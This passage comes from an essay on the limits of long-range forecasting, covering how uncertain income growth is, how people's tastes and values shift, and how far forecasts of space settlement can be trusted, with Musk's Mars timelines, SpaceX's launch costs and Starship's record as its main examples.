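Income is also hard to forecast. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) put American output per person at $3,560 in 1965. They thought it could be anywhere from under $5,000 to over $15,000 by 2000, at 1965 prices, and their best estimate of total output was near the top of its range. If output per person had grown only as fast as productivity, it would have reached about $6,600. It actually grew somewhat faster, because a larger share of Americans had jobs, but it ended up far below the top of the range.

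That threefold range comes from a difference of about three percentage points in annual growth, between roughly 1% and 4.2%. If income grows at a rate *g* for *t* years, it multiplies by (1 + *g*)ᵗ, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the result:

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 times | 1.28 times | 1.64 times | 2.7 times |
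| 2% | 1.22 times | 1.64 times | 2.69 times | 7.2 times |
| 3% | 1.34 times | 2.09 times | 4.38 times | 19.2 times |

If a forecaster expects 3% annual growth and the actual rate is 2%, the forecast will be about 10% too high after ten years and 165% too high after a century. Keynes's range of four to eight times over a century corresponds to growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. He had to predict the growth rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, so he was probably lucky as well as perceptive.

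Individual countries are even harder to forecast. Kahn and Wiener excluded surprises from their main projection, including 10% annual growth in China. China later grew at about that rate for three decades. Their table for 2000 also included a prosperous Soviet Union of 350 million people, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by then.

A forecaster can respond by giving a range instead of a single number, provided that outcomes fall within the range as often as the forecaster claims. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether simple statistical models can produce such ranges. They used 136 series of economic data from up to 18 countries, most going back to the 1870s. For growth in income per person, they started with data from 1871 to 1918 and had each model give a range for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years.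 They then moved forward one year at a time, repeating the test until the data ended in 2020.

Each range was supposed to have a 68% chance of containing the outcome, so a well-calibrated model would succeed about 68% of the time. The table gives the median success rates for variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth in income per person, inflation and share returns.

| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
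|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every year as independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| AR(1): part of this year's departure from the average carries over to the next | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| MWd: uses slow waves in the data and allows for different degrees of persistence | 73% | 67% | 58% |

The AR(1) and MWd models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. Interest rates and other variables that wander without returning to a fixed average needed a different model, a random walk, which uses the latest value as its central forecast. The random walk was also reasonably well calibrated at both horizons, though its success rate at 25 years varied a lot between series.

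No model was well calibrated at 50 years. The AR(1) model had a median success rate of 54%, but half of its success rates were below 28% or above 80%. The test is also weak at that distance, because a century of outcomes contains only two separate 50-year periods. A forecast of average income for 2050 can come with a range that has some track record. For 2076, Lunsford and West found no model whose range they would call reliable, and Keynes was forecasting twice as far ahead.

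### Why income doesn't settle affordability

Suppose moving to Mars costs ten years of average pay, a figure invented for illustration. If the price stays the same while incomes grow by 2% a year, the move will cost about 17 months' pay after a century. At 3% growth, it will cost about six months' pay. Either way the move looks affordable, but only because we assumed the price stays the same.

Relative prices, meaning the prices of things compared with one another, change a great deal as countries grow richer. Manufacturers find ways to make a washing machine with less labour, so buying one takes fewer hours of pay. But if a teacher has twenty pupils today and twenty in seventy years, and teachers' pay quadruples along with everyone else's, the cost per pupil quadruples too. A family with four times the income would spend the same share of it on school as before. Economists call this cost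 disease, and it affects most services that depend on human time.

A settlement would need both hardware and human work. In a hypothetical settlement, a place costs 100 units, half for rockets and equipment and half for the work of doctors, teachers and maintenance crews. Over seventy years the hardware becomes 90% cheaper, while pay quadruples and the work takes as many hours as before. The hardware now costs 5 and the work costs 200, so the total has risen to 205. For a family whose income has also quadrupled, the share of income needed to buy a place has fallen by about half. A forecaster who applied the 90% fall to the whole price would expect that share to fall by 97.5%. Robots could reduce the hours of work, but the forecaster would have to predict that as well.

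Families also spend their extra income on things that nobody was selling when the forecaster wrote. Kahn and Wiener's list of likely inventions included both pocket phones and individual flying platforms, and a forecaster could not have worked out which of the two people would buy just from knowing how rich they would be in 2000. Each new product people buy leaves less money for the one in the forecast, which also has to compete with cheaper ways of doing the same job, as private planes did with airlines.

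### A family that doesn't hire a cook

Economists measure how spending responds to income with the income elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in their income, with prices held fixed. A good is called a necessity if its elasticity is between 0 and 1, and a luxury if it is above 1. If the elasticity stays constant and a family's income quadruples, the amount it buys is multiplied by 4 raised to the power of the elasticity. The family buys twice as much at an elasticity of 0.5, four times as much at 1 and sixteen times as much at 2. Crafts quotes a historian who called voluntary retirement a luxury good, and its spread in Britain fits that description.

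An elasticity can be correct and still give the wrong forecast. Consider a family with an income of $50,000 that spends $2,000 a year on avoiding cooking, mostly on takeaways. A forecaster knows that the elasticity for this kind of spending is 1.5 and correctly predicts that the family's income will quadruple to $200,000, after inflation, in seventy years. Its spending on avoiding cooking should then rise to

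$2,000 × 4^1.5 = $2,000 × 8 = $16,000.

A part-time cook costs $15,000 a year, so the forecaster predicts that the family will hire one. Rich families already do.

But everyone else has become four times richer too, including cooks. A part-time cook now costs $60,000, nearly four times what the family is willing to spend. Somebody has also invented a machine that makes decent meals for $6,000 a year. The family buys the machine, spends the other $10,000 on restaurants, and never hires a cook. The forecaster correctly predicted the family's income and that it would pay eight times as much to avoid cooking.

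If this family alone had become richer, the cook would still have cost $15,000 and the prediction would probably have come true. This is why the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to what ordinary families will do when they have the same income. Keynes partly saw this, since he expected people to do more for themselves than the rich of 1930 did. A few very rich people have already bought short trips to space, but that is little evidence that ordinary families will buy them once they are as rich. The trips would also have to become much cheaper relative to wages and still appeal to people more than whatever else they could buy by then.

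## Can people's future wants be forecast?

People's future wants can be forecast only in part. Even if a forecaster knew future incomes and prices, they would still have to predict what people would choose. People underestimate how much their own tastes will change, and they rely too much on their own tastes when guessing other people's. Population averages are easier to predict because they can change slowly even when individuals change a lot, and one forecast about values in Western Europe held up for more than thirty years. But social scientists have struggled to beat simple extrapolation even a year ahead, and extrapolation fails when a trend starts or reverses.

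### People expect to stay as they are

There is reason to distrust people's own predictions of what they will want in ten years. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that adults of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next.

In their largest study, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. The psychologists compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group remembered.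 A study of 2,717 people's values, such as the importance of security or success, gave the same result, though the gap narrowed with age.

Their study of preferences is more useful for forecasting wants. The 7,130 participants named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. One group reported whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the other predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. Again, people predicted fewer changes than those a decade older reported. Memory errors are probably less of a problem here, because people are less likely to forget who their best friend was than how outgoing they used to be.

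The last study measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week.

### How large is the mistake?

The journalist Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that nobody in these studies had made a prediction and then come back ten years later to check it. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know what their old favourite band has done since and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times.

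Quoidbach and his colleagues had partly anticipated the first complaint. They compared their results with MIDUS, an American survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In their own study, the agreement was 0.51 between people's current and remembered answers, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. So the memories showed about the right amount of change and the predictions too little, though the two surveys used different questionnaires.

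Jarrett's other objection, that predicting no change may be sensible and not an illusion, is harder to answer. If a woman is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less, her best single guess is that she will stay the same, even though she is certain to change. To get around this problem, the psychologists asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same gap. The study of preferences also avoids the problem, because people could say that their favourite food would be different without naming the new one.

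Two later papers used MIDUS to check predictions against what happened, and reached opposite conclusions. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) looked at 2,390 adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. About nine years later, 38% turned out to have predicted the amount of change correctly, while 26% had expected too much and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change. But among the people who were wrong, more had expected too little change than too much.

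In their reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) calculated that people's ratings moved, on average, 0.15 points more than those people had predicted, a small error on a scale from 0 to 10. They also explained that the average rating had hardly moved in thirty years because individuals' rises and falls roughly cancelled out, just as the lifts in a skyscraper go up and down all day while their average height stays about the same.

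*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups changed more than they had predicted, mainly because they had not expected to get worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell by an average of about 12 points had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 points had predicted about 8.

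Some of this apparent change is noise. When a separate group of people took the same five-question personality test twice within two weeks, the correlation between their answers was about 0.8, although few of them can have changed much in that time. People who rate themselves and predict next year's rating in the same sitting will be more consistent than people who rate themselves twice, a year apart. So actual change would look larger than predicted change even if people understood themselves perfectly.

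Averages over large groups have less of this problem, because random errors mostly cancel out. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared 887 Americans' estimates of how much various characteristics change between ages 15 and 90 with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. In the surveys, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The Americans thought it changed less than almost anything else on the list.

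The illusion is probably real but smaller than the first headlines suggested. It may also vary between countries. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found cultural differences when they compared about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley, interviewed by WFSU (2013), suggested a simple correction, which is to use your last ten years as a guide to the next ten. This helps predict how much you will change, but not in what direction. A man who has replaced three of his five favourite things since 2016 can expect to replace several more by 2036, but he can't tell what the new ones will be. If he says today that he would move to Mars in 2036, his past changes are a reason to be less sure of that, but not to predict that he will want something else in particular.

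### Projection bias

The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, described a similar mistake with a formula. They argue that people generally know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. The predicted taste therefore lies between today's taste and the true future one:

predicted taste = (1 − α) × true future taste + α × today's taste.

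In their notation, u(c, s) is the enjoyment a person gets from consuming c when in state s, such as being hungry. A person who is now in state s′ predicts

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

The number α runs from 0, where the person predicts perfectly, to 1, where she assumes she will always feel as she does today.

Suppose a 30-year-old is deciding whether to move permanently to a small settlement. He would enjoy life there at 8 out of 10 now, but only at 3 out of 10 by the time he is 40, and life on Earth would be worth 4 throughout. If his α is 0.4, he predicts that at 40 he will rate the settlement at

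0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.

He has allowed for the novelty wearing off, but he still expects to prefer the settlement when he is 40. In fact, he will wish then that he had stayed on Earth.

A snack experiment gives a rough idea of how large α can be. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. The workers chose either late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, or just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

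| | Snack arrives when they will be hungry | Snack arrives when they will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If we treat these percentages as tastes, the figure for hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should have been 26%, but their present hunger raised it to 42%. That error is 16 of the 52 points between 26% and 78%, so α is about 0.31. For full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry, the error is 22 of the 52 points, so α is about 0.42. The workers made these errors even though they were used to being hungry in the afternoon.

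Forecasters have to predict what other people will want, and people project their tastes onto others too. In another experiment that Loewenstein and his colleagues describe, some people received a coffee mug and others did not. The owners wanted an average of $6.37 to sell, while the others would pay $1.85 to buy. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. In the formula, α was about 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers, so each side gave its own valuation nearly half the weight.

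A forecaster who loves the idea of living in space is in much the same position as the mug owners. Their 0.46 does not apply to him, because valuing a mug has little in common with predicting what people will want in 2100. But unlike them, he gets no reward for accuracy and may not live to find out whether he was right.

Projection can also make people too pessimistic. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who were not on dialysis guessed that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, while dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56. The patients had got used to dialysis more than outsiders imagined, and settlers might get used to a sealed habitat in the same way. Noise from the habitat's fans and pumps, which would have to run day and night, is a possible exception, since people expect to get used to noise but tend to find it more irritating over time.

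### Whose values?

Over decades, people also change their minds about matters deeper than snacks and music, such as how many children to have or what a government should spend money on. Iklé (1971), who worked at RAND, argued in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values* that forecasters neglected these changes because they were hard to predict. He thought a forecaster could safely ignore them for perhaps three to five years, but no longer.

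He identified three ways in which values enter a forecast. People's future values are part of what the forecaster has to predict, because they shape everything else. Planners who use the forecast need their own values to decide which outcomes are better. And forecasters choose their topics based on what worries them at the time.

Iklé illustrated the first with housing. A city deciding how many homes to build needs a population forecast, which depends on how many children parents will want and perhaps on what legislators will permit. Hungary legalised abortion in 1956, and its birth rate fell from an average of 21 per thousand people in the five years before to 15 in the five years after. In 1950, anyone forecasting Hungary's population would have needed to foresee that change in the law. Western countries had also been relaxing their abortion laws for ten or fifteen years when Iklé wrote,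 and he thought it pertinent, but perhaps embarrassing, to ask whether anyone could have predicted this 15 or 20 years earlier.

The second problem is whose preferences should count. Homes and streets last for decades, so a city planner can build for current residents or for the next generation, who may want to live differently. Iklé noticed that some planners avoid this choice by presenting the future they prefer as inevitable. The founders of a space settlement would face an extreme form of this problem, because their children would grow up in a place the founders had designed for themselves, and the children might be unable to leave.

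On the third point, Iklé mentioned that Western economists had only recently noticed that their forecasts left out pollution. O'Neill's colonies also fit the pattern, since he offered them as an answer to overcrowding and energy shortages, two major worries of the early 1970s.

In *Looking Forward* (1969), the American designer and futurist Jacque Fresco held that you can predict the future by working out what values people will have and deriving the rest from them. But he gave no method for discovering those values, and he described future people as sharing his own, which corresponds to α = 1 in the formula. They would be free of bias, open to experiment in every part of life, and determined to settle all problems by checking the facts.

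The blogger who gave Kurzweil and Kaku their low scores found no accurate predictions among those of Fresco's whose dates had passed. Fresco's assumption about values can't explain all of these failures, because he also expected computers to solve almost any problem. But assuming that everyone in the future would think like him let him skip the hardest part of the forecast, which is working out what people with other values would choose.

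### Waiting for the next generation

The best-known success in forecasting values came from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart's 1971 paper "The Silent Revolution in Europe", which drew on surveys in six West European countries. The surveys asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. Young people were far more likely than their grandparents to be postmaterialists.

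He argued that people form their basic priorities while growing up and mostly keep them. Older Europeans had grown up with war and scarcity, and younger ones with peace and rising incomes. If he was right, postmaterialism would spread as the older generations died, even if nobody changed their mind.

The arithmetic is simple. Imagine three generations of equal size, of whom 10%, 20% and 40% are postmaterialists, with the youngest highest. The average is about 23%. After 25 years the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up. If the new one is also at 40%, the average is now

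(20% + 40% + 40%) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%,

and 25 years after that it reaches 40%.

In the first surveys, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one across the six countries. In 2008 Inglehart reported that the two groups were roughly equal in size. He was judging his own forecast, but unlike most long-range forecasters, he had published it in advance with a mechanism and a way to measure the result.

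Like forecasts of world population, the forecast benefited from the fact that many of the adults of 2000 were already alive in 1971, and some of their views were already known. Individuals could change their views without undermining the forecast, as long as those changes roughly cancelled out within each generation. Forecasts that look further ahead have less of this advantage, since nearly all the adults of 2100 have yet to be born.

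Critics objected that one of the four goals is about rising prices, so people give more materialist answers when inflation is high. Inflation was much higher in the 1970s than in the early 2000s, which could explain part of the shift. Inglehart accepted that inflation affected people's answers in the short run, but pointed out that the gap between generations persisted through good and bad economic times.

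The forecast was also very general. A forecaster who knew that more Europeans would care about self-expression could have predicted that they would support ambitious space projects, or that they would want to spend the money on protecting the Earth instead. Both O'Neill's supporters and their opponents could have expected support from Inglehart's postmaterialists.

### Experts against simple rules

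Some psychologists hoped to predict cultural change from its causes. Varnum and Grossmann reported that in the United States, individualism rose after affluence increased and work shifted toward white-collar jobs, and gender equality rose after infectious disease declined. They suggested that models built on such findings might help predict what societies would be like in 2047 or 2117.

Grossmann then helped organise a test over a much shorter period. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of researchers forecast American attitudes and feelings, month by month, from May 2020 to April 2021. The twelve measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. Every team received more than three years of past data.

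The organisers compared the teams with three simple methods, which were using the historical average, assuming future changes would be like random past ones, and extending a straight line. The social scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the twelve measures. They did no better than 802 members of the public on eight. In a second round six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat all three simple methods on five measures. But on polarisation, their errors were about twice as large as those from a straight line.

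Teams in the tournament did better if they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. But only one of the top teams from the first round also won in the second, so much of the top teams' success was probably luck. One researcher, quoted in PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), called the results "similarly disappointing" to those of a companion study of psychologists' predictions, though the psychologists in that study were more aware of how uncertain such predictions are.

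The first year of a pandemic was unusually hard to forecast, although the simple methods were tested on the same year. A more serious limitation is that one year is too short to test the kind of forecast Inglehart made. In the example with three generations, postmaterialism rises by 10 percentage points in 25 years, or 0.4 points a year. A typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it couldn't detect a single year's change. The tournament is strong evidence that social scientists can't predict short-term movements in attitudes, but only weak evidence about slow trends over decades.

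### A trend that turned

Language models train on more writing about social change than any expert could read. Max Ghenis tested whether this helps them forecast it in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution*, using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. For 16 questions, the models forecast how answers would change between 2010 and 2024. They got the direction right 94% of the time, with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a simple baseline. But the models had trained on text from most of the years they were forecasting, so they may have reproduced some of the answers from that text.

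A fairer test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, to forecast the 2024 survey. It forecast that 69% of Americans would say same-sex relations were "not wrong at all", with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%, down from 62% in 2021. It also forecast that 73% would support legal marijuana, but 68.5% did, which was again outside its 90% range. Newer models are much more capable, but the same test wouldn't be fair for them if their training data includes the 2024 results.

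The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations may not last. It came in a polarised election year, and the survey's method of collecting answers had changed. But Ghenis also cites research that found falling support for LGBTQ+ rights on several measures, with some of the sharpest drops among young people. If young people keep those views, new generations could start to lower average acceptance, which most observers had for decades expected them to raise.

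Extrapolation would have failed even more badly at the start of this trend. Acceptance rose only from 11% in 1973 to 13% in 1990. A forecaster who extended that line to 2021 would have predicted about 17%, but the actual figure was 62%. Acceptance rose 20 points between 2010 and 2021, which is too fast for generational replacement alone to explain, so millions of adults must have changed their minds.

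This one question shows why a forecaster should be cautious in predicting attitudes to living in space. If few people want to live there today, that is weak evidence about what people will want in 2075, because a view can go from rare to common in thirty years. A rise in enthusiasm over the next decade would also be weak evidence, because it could stop or reverse. Both are reasons to widen the forecast's range, but not to move its centre towards what the forecaster would like.

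### Are needs steadier than wants?

If wants are this hard to predict, a forecaster might do better to start from needs. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasts of needs are more accurate than forecasts of wants, so the argument for this is mostly biological. Human bodies change very slowly, so people in 2100 will almost certainly need food, water, sleep and protection from the cold. They will probably also need company, since people in every known society have lived in groups.

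The things people need to function in their society are less stable. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer in his own day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. In 1990 nobody needed a mobile phone to open a bank account or board a plane, but in some places it is now difficult to do either without one. A forecaster can be confident that people will need to take part in their society, but can't know what that will require without predicting what the society will be like.

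Even when a need stays the same, the way people meet it can change. According to the US Census Bureau, people living alone made up 7.7% of American households in 1940 and 27.6% in 2020. People needed shelter and company just as much in 2020, but many more of them lived alone and found company outside the home. Household size matters to a planner like the one in Iklé's example because a city of a million people needs 250,000 homes if an average of four people live in each, and 400,000 if the average is 2.5.

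Keynes and the forecasters of private planes likewise foresaw what people would need better than what they would choose. How well a space settlement could meet even a stable need, such as company, depends on habits that nobody can predict. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so a settler could send messages to friends at home but never have a live conversation with them. People in 2100 might not mind this much if they socialise mostly with their neighbours, but if they spend their evenings talking to friends on other continents, as many people already do, moving to Mars would mean giving up those conversations.

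## What do current forecasts of space settlement rest on?

Current forecasts of space settlement rest mainly on cheaper rockets, for which the evidence is strongest. SpaceX, the company behind the boldest forecasts, already launches far more often than NASA's planners expected the Shuttle to fly. Its founder, Elon Musk, has usually missed his own deadlines by years, but some of the engineering he promised now works. There is much less evidence that anybody would pay for a settlement, that children could grow up healthy in one, or that enough people would want to stay.

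### Musk's dates

In a talk in Mexico in September 2016, Musk said that a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure. A year later, in Australia, he showed a slide with two cargo ships landing on Mars in 2022 and the first people going in 2024. "That's not a typo," he said, "although it is aspirational." In January 2020 he answered yes when somebody on Twitter asked whether he meant a million people on Mars by 2050.

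In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars. He thought the Moon city could take less than ten years and the Mars city more than twenty, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reports that in July he hoped to take up to "tens of thousands" of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted that the number was outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there. Even if he is right, those people might be workers on temporary postings rather than settlers.

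Musk's statements from that summer are hard to reconcile. In *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, Zimmerman (2026) reported that Musk wanted to send the first materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026, but also that he hoped to start sending material to Mars within seven years. In December, Kommersant reported that he hoped for a Moon landing in late 2028 and an uncrewed Mars landing in five or six years.

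The table lists earlier dates that have passed. Starship is the large rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016: an uncrewed Dragon capsule lands on Mars | As early as 2018 | SpaceX cancelled the project in 2017 | Never happened |
| September 2017: two cargo ships land on Mars | 2022 | None; Musk now hopes for 2031 or 2032 | 9 or 10 years, if he is right |
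| September 2017: first people go to Mars | 2024 | None; an uncrewed landing is to come first | At least 7 years, if he is right |
| September 2019: Starship reaches orbit | Within six months | 28 September 2026 | About 6.5 years |
| August 2026: SpaceX tries to catch Starship's upper stage | End of August 2026 | Caught on 14 November 2026 | About 2.5 months |

In 2017 the first cargo landing on Mars was expected in about five years, and in December 2026 it was still expected in five or six. The expected wait has not shortened in nine years, whereas the wait for American air taxis did shorten despite similar delays. Part of the latest Mars delay comes from the decision to go to the Moon first rather than from engineering trouble.

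All the dates in the table are about transport. Nobody can yet score Musk's forecasts of a city, because the 40 to 100 years he gave in 2016 are counted from when the first ship leaves. *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted industry on the Moon and Mars would more than double every year until it reached natural limits. Doubling every year multiplies an industry about a thousandfold in a decade, but neither the Moon nor Mars has any industry yet, and we can't work out from a growth rate when the first factory will open.

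### Governments are planning bases

The American and Chinese governments have less ambitious plans. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the Moon by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030. China intends to land astronauts before 2030 and, with Russia and other partners, to complete a basic version of a research station near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. The partners want the station to be able to run for long periods with nobody inside, so it may not be a staffed base at first.

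American dates for returning to the Moon have also slipped. The target set in 2004 was 2020, the one set in 2019 was 2024, and the current one is 2028. But the time between setting the target and the planned landing has shortened from sixteen years to five, and now to between two and three. Musk's date and the government's are not independent evidence, because Starship is one of the two landers NASA is paying companies to develop. A landing in 2028 would be weak evidence that a settlement will follow, since six Apollo crews landed on the Moon and nobody built a base there.

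### A million people on Mars, "considered improbable"

Musk also stands to gain financially if forecasts of a Mars city come true. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the board granted him a billion restricted shares in January 2026. He keeps them only if SpaceX establishes a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants" and meets market-value targets, which rise in fifteen steps from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion.

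Each fifteenth of the award has its own market-value step, so if the colony existed, a market value of $500 billion would be enough to release the first fifteenth. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported that the shares depended on the top step of $7.5 trillion. Whitehouse (2026), in *Elon Musk is deluded about life on Mars*, thinks the market value could reach $7.5 trillion but that the colony is impossible.

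SpaceX valued the shares at $90 to $96 each, or more than $90 billion in total, but by the end of March 2026 it had recorded none of this as an expense because it considered the colony improbable. Under American accounting rules, a company starts recording the cost of such an award once it judges that the condition will probably be met, which accountants often take to mean a chance of at least about 70%. A company could therefore treat a colony as improbable whether it thought the chance was 50% or one in a million.

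To value the award, SpaceX assumed a term of 30 years. This is the midpoint of a range from 10 to 50 years, not a forecast of when the colony will exist. Musk must still work for the company when the board certifies the colony. He would be 84 after 30 years and 104 after 50.

Musk's share award is weak evidence that the board expects a Mars colony. If nobody ever moves to Mars, he can never sell the shares, and shareholders lose little money. He can vote the shares in the meantime, so the award gives him more control of the company whether or not anyone goes.

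### What it costs to launch a kilogram

SpaceX's record on launch prices is much better than its record on Mars. NASA's *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) put the cost of reaching low Earth orbit at about $54,500 a kilogram on the Shuttle and $2,700 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The second figure is too low, because it divides the price of a flight that recovers the booster, or first stage, by the larger load that the rocket can carry when SpaceX throws the booster away. With a list price of about $70 million in 2025 and a load of about 17.5 tonnes, the price is closer to

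$70,000,000 ÷ 17,500 kg = $4,000 a kilogram.

That is still less than a tenth of the Shuttle's cost. SpaceX also flies often, which the Shuttle never did. It launched more than 130 Falcon rockets in 2024, about as many flights as the Shuttle made in thirty years, and by March 2026 it had reused a booster 34 times.

SpaceX has not passed all of its savings on to customers. The list price was $62 million in 2018 and has fallen only slightly since then after inflation, even though the company has become much better at reusing boosters. A company with few close rivals can keep the savings. Anyone who predicts cheap tickets because costs are falling must also assume competition, or a company that chooses to charge less than it could.

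SpaceX expects launch costs to fall much further. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, receives some of his share options only if the cost per ton to orbit falls by 50%, 80% and 90% from its level in April 2022. Other options in the same grant depend on cutting the cost of Starlink, its satellite internet service. At the end of 2025, more than two million of the grant's options were still unearned, so SpaceX had not met all of the targets.

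Musk has been more optimistic. In February 2022 he said he was highly confident that a Starship flight would cost less than $10 million within two or three years. With a load of 100 tonnes, that would be less than $100 a kilogram, under a fortieth of the Falcon 9 price. Three years later, Starship had not put a satellite into orbit.

### Starship's record

The first thirteen Starship flights were deliberately suborbital. The fourteenth reached orbit on 28 September 2026, although one of the upper stage's six engines shut down during ascent (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). It released 26 Starlink satellites and came down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six. According to SpaceX's own summary, reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), engineers soon made contact with every satellite.

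SpaceX wants to catch both stages of Starship with the arms of its launch tower so it can reuse them quickly. *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the booster catch on the fifteenth flight, though it had caught boosters on three earlier flights. *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the upper stage stayed up for most of a day before the tower caught it, the first time it had caught an upper stage. Musk had given this catch a 50% to 60% chance. We can't tell from one success whether he is well calibrated, but a probability for a clearly defined event within a few months is much easier to check than a predicted date for a city in space.

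Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that the rocket must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars. These include quick reuse and refuelling in orbit, which is needed because a Starship carrying a heavy load uses most of its propellant to get there. In September, Musk expected to refly both stages around the end of the year and to refly them rapidly during 2027.

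Rough arithmetic shows how much Musk's lunar forecast depends on both. Suppose SpaceX takes 20,000 people to the Moon in ten years, with 100 on each ship, and each ship needs ten tanker flights to refuel it. That would take 200 trips and 2,000 tanker flights, an average of 220 launches a year. Falcon's record suggests a mature rocket could fly that often. But Starship made its first two orbital flights only in the autumn of 2026. It would have to reach that rate quickly and start carrying people, or fly far more often in the later years.

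### Robots before people

SpaceX plans to send robots ahead to build what people need to survive. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told Zimmerman that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up". He expects satellites to supply the computing power, so the robots would not need to carry their own powerful AI systems.

If robots could build habitats, better AI would ease the shortage of skilled labour that O'Neill's plan faced. It would matter most on Mars, where radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer a machine in real time. A signal reaches the Moon in a little over a second, so people on Earth could take over when a lunar robot got stuck. But nobody has yet used robots to build a habitat on either world. For decades afterwards, people or machines would also have to repair the habitat, the robots and the factories that make the robots' spare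 parts.

Capable robots would also weaken one reason for sending people, as in O'Neill's later plans, so the case for settlement would depend more on people wanting to live in space.

### Who would pay?

Musk has often estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. In 2016 he set a target of $140,000 a tonne for the journey, which would make the total transport cost $140 billion. At the Falcon 9 price of $4,000 a kilogram, lifting the same cargo just to low Earth orbit would cost $4 trillion. Neither figure includes the cost of the cargo itself, and machines built to work on Mars might well cost more than their transport.

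In its June filing, SpaceX proposed raising about $75 billion by selling shares. At the Falcon 9 price, all of that money would put about 19,000 tonnes into low orbit, less than 2% of the cargo for the city. SpaceX also has other uses for the money. After merging with Musk's AI company, it lost about $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

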